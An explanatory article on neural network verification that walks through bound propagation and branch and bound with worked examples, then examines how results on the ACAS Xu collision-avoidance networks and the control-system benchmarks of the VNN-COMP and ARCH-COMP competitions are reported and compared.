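# Benchmarks for neural network verifiers, and how results on them are reported and compared

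## What a neural network verifier is asked to prove

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a neural network obeys a stated rule on every input in a given region, or else to find an input that violates it. The network is a fixed function that takes a list of numbers, passes it through several layers of simple arithmetic, and outputs another list of numbers. Testing a sample of inputs cannot prove the rule, because even a narrow range of real numbers contains infinitely many of them. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) warn in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* that a network that does well on a large sample may still go wrong on new inputs. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) count more than a dozen verifiers. Their developers compare them on shared test problems, and the resulting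 tables are hard to understand without some idea of what the programs compute.

### Networks, properties and instances

A layer consists of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds them up together with a constant, and applies an activation function to the sum. The usual choice in this field is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes max(0, z). The neuron is active if the sum is positive, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and inactive if the sum is negative, which ReLU replaces with 0. Everything else in such a network is linear. Without the ReLUs, the layers would combine into one linear formula, whose largest value over a box of inputs is easy to calculate. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which introduced an early verifier of the same name, attributes the difficulty of the problem to the activation functions.

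The rule takes the form of a property: a set of allowed inputs, together with a condition that the outputs must meet for all of them. Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, write it as an implication, with N for the network, φ for the input set and ψ for the set of acceptable outputs:

for every x in φ, N(x) lies in ψ.

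A single x in φ whose output falls outside ψ refutes the property, and that x is a counterexample.

An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances that are published and scored together. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a classifier of handwritten digits. For that classifier, one image, a bound on how far the image may change and a time limit make an instance, and the instances for 100 images might make a benchmark.

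For each instance, a verifier tries to decide whether the description of a counterexample is satisfiable. A result of "unsat" therefore means that no counterexample exists and the property holds, while "sat" means that a counterexample exists and the property fails. These labels come from solvers for Boolean satisfiability and look backwards to most newcomers. A run can also end with "unknown", when the tool stops without an answer, or with a timeout, when it reaches the time limit. Neither of these outcomes is evidence about the network.

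### An example to check by hand

Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, explain their verifier ReluVal on a toy network that steers an unmanned aircraft. The input x is the distance to an intruder, the input y is the intruder's angle of approach, and the output is a steering angle. There are two ReLU neurons, a and b:

a = ReLU(2x + 3y)

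b = ReLU(x + y)

output = a − b

The input box is x from 4 to 6 and y from 1 to 5, and the property is that the output never exceeds 20.

The simplest way to bound the output is interval arithmetic, which carries only a lowest and a highest value from each step to the next. The sum 2x + 3y is smallest at 8 + 3 = 11 and largest at 12 + 15 = 27, so a lies in [11, 27]. Similarly, b lies in [5, 11]. The lower bound on the difference is the lowest a minus the highest b, which is 0, and the upper bound is the highest a minus the lowest b, which is 22. Since 22 is above the limit of 20, this calculation does not prove that the difference stays within the limit.

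Now cut the box in two at y = 3 and repeat the arithmetic on each half.

| Input box | a | b | Interval bounds on the output | True range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x in [4, 6], y in [1, 5] | [11, 27] | [5, 11] | [0, 22] | [6, 16] |
| x in [4, 6], y in [1, 3] | [11, 21] | [5, 9] | [2, 16] | [6, 12] |
| x in [4, 6], y in [3, 5] | [17, 27] | [7, 11] | [6, 20] | [10, 16] |

Neither half can exceed 20, and together they cover the whole box. The property holds and the answer is unsat.

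The first bound was too loose because interval arithmetic treats a and b as independent. A value of 22 requires a = 27, which happens only at x = 6 and y = 5, and b = 5, which happens only at x = 4 and y = 1, so no single input can produce it. For this network, the upper bound exceeds the true maximum by the width of the x range plus the width of the y range, which is 2 + 4 = 6 before the cut and 2 + 2 = 4 after it.

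With a limit of 18 on the same network, the property still holds, but proving it requires halving until there are four boxes. With a limit of 15, the property is false and the answer is sat, since x = 6 and y = 5 give 27 − 11 = 16. With a limit of exactly 16, the property is true, but interval arithmetic can never prove it. Any box containing the corner x = 6, y = 5 still has some width after any number of cuts, so its upper bound stays above 16.

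ReluVal has a better method for such cases. Both sums are positive everywhere in the box, so both neurons are always active and the ReLUs change nothing. ReluVal can therefore carry the formulas forward and subtract them, which gives (2x + 3y) − (x + y) = x + 2y, a value between 6 and 16. This proves the limit of 20, and even the limit of 16, without cutting the box. The method fails when a neuron's sum is negative for some inputs in the box and positive for others, because no single linear formula then describes the neuron's output, so ReluVal has to use looser bounds.

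### Bound propagation and branch and bound

Bound propagation computes, layer by layer, limits that the network's values cannot exceed. Its crudest form uses intervals, while current tools mostly use linear formulas. Branch and bound splits an undecided problem into smaller ones and bounds each until all are decided. Most modern verifiers combine the two methods, according to *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026).

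The verifier closes a part of the problem when the bounds on that part satisfy the property. If they do not, the property may really be violated there, or loose bounds may have caused a false alarm, as with the 22 above. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes how a false alarm leads to a further split. The instance is unsat once every part is closed, and sat as soon as any part yields a counterexample.

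The example split the input box. This suits networks with few inputs, but halving each of d inputs once produces 2^d boxes, which is 4 for two inputs and 32 for five. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, so the number of boxes would have more than 900 digits. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) reports that input splitting becomes drastically less efficient as the number of inputs grows. The alternative is to split on a neuron and treat its active and inactive cases as separate problems.

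Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*, give a small network where it matters which neuron the verifier splits on first. Its inputs are x₁ in [−1, 1] and x₂ in [0, 1], its output is −ReLU(2x₁) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the question is whether the output can be −0.5 or below. Both neurons are undecided, meaning that each can be active or inactive over this input range. If the verifier splits on the first neuron, the inactive case has x₁ ≤ 0, so x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0. The second neuron is then inactive as well, the output is 0, and the verifier can rule out this branch. The active case contains the point (0.3, 0.7), where the output is −0.6, so the answer is sat. If the verifier split on the second neuron first, the first neuron would still be undecided in the inactive case, and that branch would need another split.

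With N undecided neurons, there are up to 2^N combinations of active and inactive. The networks that Katz and colleagues verified, early prototypes of an aircraft collision-avoidance system named ACAS Xu, have 300 ReLU neurons each, which gives more than 10^90 combinations. Katz and colleagues also proved the problem NP-complete, so no known method stays fast in the worst case. Good bounds make verification feasible because each neuron they fix as always active or always inactive halves the number of combinations left.

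Running time depends on how many neurons are undecided, and that number depends on the input region as much as on the size of the network. Wang and colleagues' toy network has no undecided neurons over its input box, but a wider box that included negative values would leave both neurons undecided. The same network can therefore supply some instances that take a fraction of a second and others that no tool finishes.

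### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if it never declares a property proven when it is false. Interval arithmetic is sound in theory because its bounds may be too wide but never too narrow, though rounding inside the computer can break this guarantee. SobolBox, an entrant in VNN-COMP 2026, instead samples the network at many points, uses optimisation to push the outputs towards their extremes, and answers unsat if the extremes it finds stay within the limit. It may miss a worse input between those points, and the tool's own description, which Ladner and colleagues reprint, calls its unsat answers "high-confidence but unsound".

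A verifier is complete if it decides every instance, given enough time. Splitting on neurons can make a verifier complete for ReLU networks, because once every neuron has a fixed state, the network is linear and an exact solver can decide the instance. Interval arithmetic with input splitting is not complete, as the limit of 16 showed. Many useful tools are incomplete by design. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple baseline in the same competition, searches for a counterexample, then computes bounds without any splitting, and returns unknown if neither step succeeds. With a time limit of two minutes, a complete tool and an incomplete one may leave the same instances undecided.

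### A network alone, and a network in a loop

Most instances concern a network on its own. The most common property is local robustness of an image classifier, which requires the network's top-scoring class to stay the same however the pixel values of a given image change, as long as each changes by at most ε. One VNN-COMP benchmark sets ε to 1/255, a single step on the usual brightness scale. Each proof covers only a small box of inputs around one image. Other properties are rules that engineers define over a few sensor readings. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a rule for ACAS Xu that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and closing in.

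In the second family, the network controls a physical system, and the two together form a closed loop. The network reads the system's state and issues a command, the system moves according to its equations of motion, and the network reads the new state. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) includes a cruise control among its test cases. The car in front brakes suddenly, and the verifier must show that the car behind keeps a safe distance for the next 5 seconds, from any starting state within given ranges. The controller acts every 0.1 seconds, so the verifier has to analyze the network 50 times, with a stretch of motion after each pass. It computes the reachable set, meaning all states the system can be in at a given time, or a larger set guaranteed to contain them. Any overestimate at one step carries into the next, so one that would be harmless for a single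 pass can grow until the set is too large to prove that the car keeps a safe distance.

Tools that verify a network on its own share two file formats. ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) stores the network's layers and weights. VNN-LIB stores the property as a list of constraints that a counterexample must satisfy. For the toy aircraft, these would be the four limits on x and y and an output above 20.

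The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has been held every year since 2020 and covers networks on their own. For the 2026 edition, Ladner and colleagues ran thirteen tools from eleven teams on 30 benchmarks with 3,618 instances in total, using cloud machines of equal cost.

ARCH-COMP is a yearly competition for tools that verify physical systems, and it has had a category for neural network control systems since 2019. That year, the category had three tools and five problems, according to the *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report* (2019). Sasaki and colleagues describe the eighth edition, which had four tools and 12 benchmarks, ran everything on the same hardware and deliberately did not rank the tools.

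### What to ask of a results table

Papers on new verifiers usually report how many instances each tool solved and how long it took. A reader needs to know which instances, machine and settings were used, and who checked the answers, before treating these figures as support for a claim.

Swisa and Katz trained a program to choose which neuron to split on, and they report average times between 5.88% and 56.20% shorter than with the standard rules. The instances were 180 safety queries on the ACAS Xu networks and 3,000 robustness queries on one of those networks, so the results are weak evidence about image classifiers with thousands of inputs. The machines had one processor and 2 GB of memory, whereas most VNN-COMP entrants now run on graphics cards. Training used about 5% of the queries from each benchmark, and testing used the rest. The robustness test therefore used the same network as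 the training. The safety queries covered four properties on each of 45 networks, and only about nine of those queries were used for training, so most of the networks in that test were new to the program. All 45 have the same number of neurons and the same task, though, so neither test measures how the method would do on a different kind of network. A run that hit the one-hour limit counted as one hour in the average, so a different limit would have changed the percentages.

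A benchmark's name may not be enough to describe even its instances. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) point out in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that an exact record of a verification task includes the versions of both file formats, and that people sometimes leave them out.

A sat answer is easier to check than an unsat answer because it comes with a counterexample. In VNN-COMP 2026, the organisers ran each reported counterexample through the network again with a standard program. Agate, a new tool, did badly partly because a last-minute bug had made its counterexamples invalid. Unsat answers in that competition came with nothing similar that the organisers could rerun, so trust in them has to rest on other evidence, such as whether any rival tool found a counterexample, or how the tool did on instances whose answers the benchmark's creators knew in advance.

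## The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks as a test case

Since 2017, developers of verifiers have tested their tools on the 45 prototype networks of the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) calls these networks the most widely used reference implementation in the literature.

### From a score table to 45 networks

Large commercial aircraft must carry TCAS, a system that warns of other traffic. ACAS X is a newer system meant to reduce both collisions and unnecessary alerts, and ACAS Xu is its version for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu gives only horizontal advice, such as a turn to the left. Its designers treat an encounter as a decision problem under uncertainty and solve it in advance, which produces a table with a score for each possible advisory in each situation.

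Katz and colleagues report that this table takes up more than 2 GB, a concern for certified aircraft hardware. They credit the solution to a 2016 conference paper by Julian, Lopez and others, who trained a neural network to approximate the table. To make lookups faster, the developers later replaced the single network with 45 networks that together need less than 3 MB. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that the compressed system did as well as the table in simulation, and that dividing the table among several small networks cut the running time to that of a table lookup.

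Each network has five inputs. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) takes the following operating ranges for them from the networks' training data. "Ownship" is the aviation term for the aircraft carrying the system.

| Input | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | distance to the intruder | 0 to 60,760 feet |
| θ | direction of the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading | −π to π radians |
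| ψ | heading of the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading | −π to π radians |
| v_own | speed of the ownship | 100 to 1,200 feet per second |
| v_int | speed of the intruder | 0 to 1,200 feet per second |

The five outputs are scores for the five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one by 3. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score, so "minimal" in a property means "chosen".

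The original table has two more dimensions, the previous advisory and the time τ until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. The developers trained 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of τ. Katz and colleagues list the values of τ as 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 seconds, but Bak and Tran print 50 in place of 40. N₂,₃ is the network for the second previous advisory, weak left, and the third value of τ, 5 seconds.

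Each of the 45 networks has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons, for a total of 300. Some papers count eight layers because they include the input and output layers. Each network has 13,305 weights and biases. At four bytes per number, the whole set takes up about 2.4 MB, which agrees with the figure of less than 3 MB.

### The ten properties

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties with Reluplex. The table gives their results from 2017, with average times per solved network.

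| Property | Requirement | Networks | Result in 2017 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: the score for clear of conflict is at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 hold, 4 timeouts | 2.7 hours |
| 2 | Same situation: clear of conflict does not have the highest score | 36 | 1 holds, 35 violated | 38 minutes |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: not clear of conflict | 42 | all hold | 11 minutes |
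| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly than the ownship: not clear of conflict | 42 | all hold | 5 minutes |
| 5 | Near intruder approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | holds | 5.4 hours |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: clear of conflict | 1 | holds | 50 hours |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | timeout | none |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left: clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | violated | 11 hours |
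| 9 | Nearby intruder, previous advisory weak right: strong left | 1 | holds | 28 hours |
| 10 | Far-away intruder: clear of conflict | 1 | holds | 5.5 hours |

Property 1 applies when the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away, the ownship flies at 1,145 feet per second or more, and the intruder flies at 60 feet per second or less. Both angles are unconstrained. Property 3 applies when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of straight ahead. The intruder's heading ψ must be at least 3.10 radians, where π would be exactly head-on, and the speeds must be at least 980 feet per second for the ownship and 960 for the intruder. Property 7 covers the entire input range of its network.

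Property 1 covers a region of about one part in 5,000 of the input range, and property 3 about one part in 40 million. Reluplex took 14 times as long per network on property 1 as on property 3. Region size is only a rough guide to running time, though, since property 5 covers an even smaller region than property 3 and still took more than five hours. One difference is that a counterexample to property 3 must give "clear of conflict" the lowest of the five scores. A counterexample to property 5 needs only one of the other four advisories to score lower than "strong right", so the verifier has four possibilities to rule out.

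A separate experiment shows the effect of region size more clearly. Katz and colleagues took one of the networks and tested whether the advisory stays the same when every input moves by at most δ from a chosen point. At one of their five points, the proof took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01, 221 seconds for 0.025, 1,331 seconds for 0.05 and 14,560 seconds for 0.1. With the same network and centre point, a region ten times as wide in each dimension took about 2,400 times as long to verify.

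A violated property is not necessarily a fault in the network. Katz and colleagues judged the 35 violations of property 2 acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The violation of property 8 was a real discrepancy between the network and the table. Simulations had already pointed to it, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

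### From 171 instances to 186

The network counts in the table add up to 171. Ladner and colleagues describe a larger set for VNN-COMP 2026, which follows later work by the Reluplex team in checking properties 1 to 4 on every network:

4 × 45 + 6 × 1 = 186.

The 15 additional instances are nine for property 2, on the networks whose previous advisory was clear of conflict, and three each for properties 3 and 4, on N₁,₇, N₁,₈ and N₁,₉. Those three networks apply when the aircraft will keep their vertical separation for at least 60 seconds and the previous advisory was clear of conflict. Repeating that advisory may be sensible there, even with an intruder straight ahead, which is probably why the original properties left these networks out. The larger set is convenient for comparing tools, but some of its instances no longer express a requirement an engineer would impose.

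The time limit comes from a competition rule that the limits for all instances in a benchmark may total at most six hours, or 21,600 seconds. Split evenly across the 186 instances, that is 116.1 seconds each, and the organisers set the limit at 116. Reluplex's average time in 2017 was longer than that on every property for which it solved any instances. Its solved instances took more than ten days of computing in total.

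### From Reluplex to the competitions

Before Reluplex, specialised verifiers had handled networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Katz and colleagues also tested general-purpose solvers on two of the ACAS Xu networks, with eight simple questions and a four-hour limit. CVC4 and Z3 answered none, Yices and MathSAT two each, and Gurobi three. Reluplex answered all eight in 93 seconds or less. The networks were thus too hard for most existing software but feasible for a specialised tool, which made them a good target for later tools.

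The team's next verifier, Marabou, appeared in 2019 and used the extended set of properties. The 2020 paper on NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, compared several tools on these networks. VNN-COMP did not score the benchmark in 2022, but in 2026 it included the benchmark in its regular track, which requires votes from at least half of the participants. The paper by Katz and colleagues has 1,327 citations in Scopus, but many of those may concern the method rather than the networks, so the count only roughly indicates how widely researchers use the test case.

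Three other benchmarks in the 2026 competition build on ACAS Xu. ReluSplitter takes instances from four sources, including ACAS Xu, and rewrites each network so that it computes the same function but has more neurons that are undecided over the input region. The other two, "isomorphic" and "monotonic" ACAS Xu, use version 2.0 of the VNN-LIB property format, which can describe properties that involve several networks or several runs of the same one.

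### Results in 2026

All thirteen tools in VNN-COMP 2026 have results on the 186 instances. In the table, "penalised" counts answers that the organisers treated as incorrect, including "sat" answers without a valid counterexample.

| Tool | Proven | Counterexample found | Solved | Share of 186 | Penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 139 | 47 | 186 | 100% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 139 | 47 | 186 | 100% | 0 |
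| Vibecheck | 139 | 47 | 186 | 100% | 0 |
| CORA | 137 | 47 | 184 | 98.9% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 139 | 44 | 183 | 98.4% | 0 |
| nnenum | 139 | 44 | 183 | 98.4% | 1 |
| Bright | 133 | 46 | 179 | 96.2% | 0 |
| Act | 132 | 46 | 178 | 95.7% | 3 |
| NNV | 130 | 47 | 177 | 95.2% | 0 |
| SobolBox | 115 | 42 | 157 | 84.4% | 0 |
| N2v | 80 | 38 | 118 | 63.4% | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 54 | 38 | 92 | 49.5% | 0 |
| Agate | 85 | 0 | 85 | 45.7% | 46 |

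Three tools solve every instance in the benchmark, and six more solve at least 95% of them. One of the three, Vibecheck, is new, and its developers built it in two months with the AI programming assistant Claude Code. A perfect result no longer distinguishes a new method from existing ones.

The organisers' list of 2026 running times begins with 45 instances that all hold, presumably property 1 on each of the 45 networks. PyRAT took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds on each, and Vibecheck between 3.3 and 5.4 seconds. Reluplex had averaged 2.7 hours, though both the machines and the methods have changed since then. The 2026 times exclude startup overhead, which for PyRAT was 7.5 seconds, longer than it took to verify any of these instances.

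Which instances are hard varies between the slower tools. On instance 43 in the organisers' list, nnenum took 61.5 seconds and Bright 20.0. On instance 53, nnenum took 6.3 seconds and Bright 98.5, close to the time limit. A paper that tests only a few "hard" instances can therefore favour one tool over another, depending on which tool's running times were used to choose them.

Verifiers usually find counterexamples quickly. Six of the first 55 instances are violated, and α,β-CROWN found a counterexample to each in under half a second. One of the six was much harder for some other tools. Act needed 76 seconds for it, NeuralSAT did not solve it, and nnenum gave its only penalised answer on it.

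SuperSimple settles 92 of the 186 instances without splitting, so about half of the benchmark is easy. It solves none of the first 45, and its proofs probably come mostly from properties 3 and 4, which have small regions and account for 90 instances. Because better splitting cannot help on instances that need none, a claim about a new splitting method should rest on the other half of the benchmark.

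The isomorphic variant still separates the leading tools. Of its 50 instances, α,β-CROWN solved all 50, PyRAT 40, Vibecheck 38 and CORA 32. All 50 instances of the monotonic variant are violated, so it doesn't test whether tools can prove that a property holds. Four tools found a counterexample for every instance.

### What five inputs make easy

Because the ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, a verifier can cut the input region into many small boxes. Cutting each input's range into 16 parts gives about a million boxes, which is manageable for a graphics card that bounds many boxes at once. PyRAT's developers split the input region this way for smaller networks and split on neurons in larger ones.

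Agate combines input splitting with plain interval arithmetic, so its results are a useful test of how much input splitting can achieve alone. It proved 85 of the 139 ACAS Xu instances in which the property holds. It proved none in the CORA benchmark of image classifiers, which have 784 or 3,072 inputs, or in the malware benchmark MalBeWare, which has about 4,000, while the best tools proved 25 and 121 respectively. Agate also proved nothing on LinearizeNN, which has four inputs but a much larger and more complicated network, so the number of inputs doesn't fully explain its failures.

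SobolBox benefits from the small number of inputs in a different way. It bases its "unsat" answers on sampling, so they are not proofs. Still, all 115 of its "unsat" answers on ACAS Xu agree with those of the tools that solved the whole benchmark, and it received no penalty. On cGAN, a benchmark that also has five inputs but far larger networks, the organisers penalised two of its answers. Good results on ACAS Xu are therefore weak evidence that a tool is sound.

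The leading tools scored equally on ACAS Xu but differed on larger problems. On TinyImageNet, a benchmark of image classifiers with 9,408 inputs, Vibecheck solved 178 of 200 instances, α,β-CROWN 177 and PyRAT 110.

ACAS Xu is still useful for finding mistakes in a new verifier or a new version of an old one. A fast tool can run the full set in a few minutes, and three tools agree on every answer, so a wrong one is immediately obvious. The properties also come from an engineering task, unlike the robustness properties of many image benchmarks. A developer of verifiers for small controllers that take a handful of sensor readings as inputs learns more from ACAS Xu than from a photograph classifier. However, the 186 instances are much less varied than a reader might expect from their number, because they use only 45 closely related networks.

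### How to tell which instances a paper used

Papers often write only "ACAS Xu" where they mean a part of the set. The total number of instances is usually the best clue.

| Instances in the table | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| 186 | properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, and 5 to 10 on one network each |
| 180 | properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks |
| 171 | all ten properties on the networks of the 2017 study |
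| 165 | properties 1 to 4 on the networks of the 2017 study |
| 90 | two of the first four properties on all 45 networks |
| 84 | properties 3 and 4 on the networks of the 2017 study |

Swisa and Katz use 180 safety queries, which exclude properties 5 to 10. Totals can also differ by one because property 6 covers two separate ranges of θ, and a tool that accepts only one box at a time has to treat it as two instances.

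If the total number of instances leaves doubt about which set a paper used, the numbers of sat and unsat results may help. The full set has 139 instances that hold (unsat) and 47 that are violated (sat). If a table reports all 186 instances as solved but has different counts, some of its answers must be wrong, unless the properties were changed. Properties 1, 3 and 4 on the networks of the 2017 study give 129 instances, none with a known violation, so that selection does not test whether a verifier can find counterexamples.

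The choice of properties can change a comparison considerably. On properties 3 and 4 alone, a tool with good bounds and poor splitting may look as strong as the best tool, but the difference would show on property 1. A paper should therefore list the property numbers, the networks used for each and the time limit, and give the results for each property separately so that readers can compare them with those of a paper that used a different part of the set.

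### Why a proven property does not make a safe aircraft

Each of the ten properties concerns a single pass through a single network, but collision avoidance is a closed loop, with a new advisory every second. Even at the highest speeds in the operating range, two aircraft flying straight at each other from 60,760 feet apart need about 25 seconds to meet, so the outcome depends on at least 25 consecutive advisories.

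Property 3 covers aircraft that approach each other at about 1,940 feet per second or more, so from 1,800 feet they meet in less than a second. A strong turn moves the ownship sideways by only a few dozen feet in that time. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, they will pass within 500 feet of each other whatever the network advises. A proof of property 3 guarantees that the network does not report a clear path in that situation, but it does not show whether the network gave useful advice half a minute earlier.

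Bak and Tran tried to answer that question for the early prototype networks. They count an encounter as unsafe if the aircraft start more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's operating range, and end up less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation. They assume that the sensors are perfect, the ownship follows each advisory exactly and immediately, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies in a straight line. These assumptions favour the system, since a real one would also have to cope with sensor noise, delays and intruders that turn.

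The analysis runs backwards from the collision. Bak and Tran divide all unsafe states into small sets and calculate, for each set, where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. This step is exact because the motion is linear as long as the turn rate is constant. If the ownship has position (x, y) and velocity (v_x, v_y), and c is its turn rate in radians per second, then

dx/dt = v_x, dy/dt = v_y, dv_x/dt = −c·v_y, dv_y/dt = c·v_x.

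The intruder obeys the same equations with c = 0. If A is the matrix of this combined system, multiplying a set of states by e^(−A) gives the states one second earlier.

The next step is to find which of these earlier states would have produced the advisory in question. Bak and Tran round the positions, the heading and the speeds to a grid before passing them to the network. Each set then contains only finitely many different inputs, so the program can run the network on all of them instead of analysing its internals. It does this for each of the five possible previous advisories, discards the states that would have led to a different advisory, and repeats the process from those that remain. If it reaches a state outside the operating range, it has found an unsafe path for the rounded system. If no earlier states remain to be explored, the rounded system is safe.

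An unsafe path in the rounded system might exist only because of the rounding, so Bak and Tran made the grid finer until they found encounters in which the original networks, without rounding, also let the aircraft collide. The favourable assumptions strengthen this result, because the collisions happen without any sensor or turning errors. The networks fail in these encounters even though property 3, for example, holds for every network that applies when the aircraft are at the same altitude.

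This result does not contradict the simulations in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, in which the compressed system did as well as the table, because a sample of encounters can miss the ones in which a system fails. The study examined only the prototype networks, so it does not show that the table, or any later version of ACAS Xu, would fail in the same encounters.

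Bak and Tran also proved the rounded system safe under the same assumptions when they restricted the ownship's speed more tightly, with a check for collisions once per second. The guarantee covers only the system with rounding, so an aircraft would have to round its inputs in the same way to benefit from it.

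## Control systems as test cases

To analyse whole encounters with ACAS Xu, Bak and Tran had to decide how the aircraft move, how often the network runs and what counts as a collision, none of which is part of the network. Anyone who defines a closed-loop instance faces similar decisions, and different decisions may lead to opposite results for the same controller. The 12 benchmarks in ARCH-COMP's category for neural network control systems contain several examples.

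### What a closed-loop instance must fix

Control engineers call the physical system the plant. Its state x is a list of numbers, such as positions and speeds, and its equations of motion have the form

dx/dt = f(x, u),

where u is the controller's command.

The controller consists of the network and any arithmetic on its inputs and outputs. In TORA, a benchmark in which a rotating weight steadies a cart on a spring, one controller's command is the network's output minus 10, while the other two controllers multiply the output by 11. A tool that leaves out this arithmetic analyses a different system.

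The control period is the time between two commands. The benchmarks use sample-and-hold, meaning the controller reads the state at the start of each period and holds its command constant until the next reading. An instance also needs an initial set, which contains all allowed starting states, and a time horizon. If outside disturbances act on the plant, the instance should also specify their limits.

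The last part is the condition. A safety condition requires the system to stay out of unsafe states, and a reach condition requires it to arrive in a target region. To prove a reach condition, a tool usually has to show that the whole reachable set is inside the target at some moment, so it needs tight bounds even when no unsafe states are nearby.

Sasaki and colleagues define the 2026 benchmarks as follows. The column of controller runs gives the time horizon divided by the control period.

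| Benchmark | State variables | Control period | Horizon | Controller runs | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control (ACC) | 6 | 0.1 s | 5 s | 50 | keep a safe distance |
| TORA, first controller | 4 | 1 s | 20 s | 20 | stay within limits |
| TORA, other two controllers | 4 | 0.5 s | 5 s | 10 | reach a target |
| Unicycle | 4 | 0.2 s | 10 s | 50 | reach a target |
| VerticalCAS | 3, plus the last advisory | 1 s | 10 s | 10 | stay 100 feet apart vertically |
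| Single pendulum | 2 | 0.05 s | 1 s | 20 | stay within limits from 0.5 s on |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 0.05 or 0.02 s | 1 or 0.4 s | 20 | stay within limits |
| Airplane | 12 | 0.1 s | 2 s | 20 | stay within limits |
| Attitude control | 6 | 0.1 s | 3 s | 30 | avoid an unsafe set |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 0.1 s | 5 s | 50 | reach a height range and stay there |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 1 s | 40 s | 40 | keep below a speed limit that depends on distance |
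| Navigation | 4 | 0.2 s | 6 s | 30 | avoid an obstacle and end in a target |
| CartPole | 4 | 0.02 s | 10 s | 500 | hold a pole upright from 8 s on |

Some benchmarks have several controllers or starting conditions, so there are 23 instances in total. In the ARCH-COMP tables, "verified" corresponds to unsat in VNN-COMP, and "falsified" corresponds to sat.

### The single pendulum, step by step

The single pendulum is a ball on a massless rod, balanced on its lower end by a motor. Its state consists of the angle θ from upright, in radians, and the angular velocity ω. The mass and the rod length are both 0.5, gravity is 1 and there is no friction, so the equations reduce to

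dθ/dt = ω

dω/dt = 2 sin θ + 8T,

where T is the motor's torque. The pendulum starts with θ between 1.0 and 1.175 and ω between 0 and 0.2. From 0.5 to 1 second, θ must stay between 0 and 1.

A tool works through the 20 control periods one at a time. In each one, it bounds the torques the network can output for the current set of states, then uses the equations of motion to enclose all states the pendulum can reach by the end of the period. The next period starts from this new set.

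If the formula T = −θ/2 − ω/4 replaces the network, the arithmetic can be done by hand. The motor then pushes back harder the further the pendulum leans and the faster it falls. The benchmark also has a discrete-time version, in which each step of 0.05 seconds adds 0.05ω to the angle and 0.05(2 sin θ + 8T) to the angular velocity.

In the first period, the torque lies between −0.6375 and −0.5. Interval arithmetic then puts the new angular velocity between −0.171 and 0.092, but its true range is −0.143 to 0.064. The lower bound combines ω = 0 with the torque −0.6375, which occurs only at ω = 0.2. This is the same mistake as with the toy aircraft network, but here the result feeds back into the controller, so wider bounds on the state give wider bounds on the torque, which widen the state bounds again.

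| Time | True range of θ | Interval bounds on θ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1.000 to 1.175 | 1.000 to 1.175 |
| 0.25 s | 0.948 to 1.151 | 0.919 to 1.180 |
| 0.5 s | 0.805 to 0.994 | 0.653 to 1.145 |

After ten periods, every trajectory is below the limit of 1, but the tool cannot prove this because its upper bound is 1.145. The true range is barely wider than at the start because the controller pulls the trajectories together, an effect that interval arithmetic does not capture.

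Splitting the initial set reduces the error. In this example, the upper bound exceeds the true maximum by 0.151, but the true maximum is only 0.006 below the limit. The excess shrinks roughly in proportion to the width of the boxes, so a uniform split would need about 25 parts in each of the two dimensions, or more than 600 boxes, to bring the excess below that margin.

Other tools track how the torque depends on the state. CROWN-Reach bounds the network's output with linear formulas and combines them with Taylor models of the plant, which are polynomials with an interval for the remaining error. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which are sets with curved boundaries. A related problem is the wrapping effect, in which a tool encloses a slanted set in a simpler shape at each step and so includes states that the system cannot reach. *ARCH-COMP22 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues,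 2022) describes how POLAR limits this by carrying some error terms as symbols instead of plain intervals.

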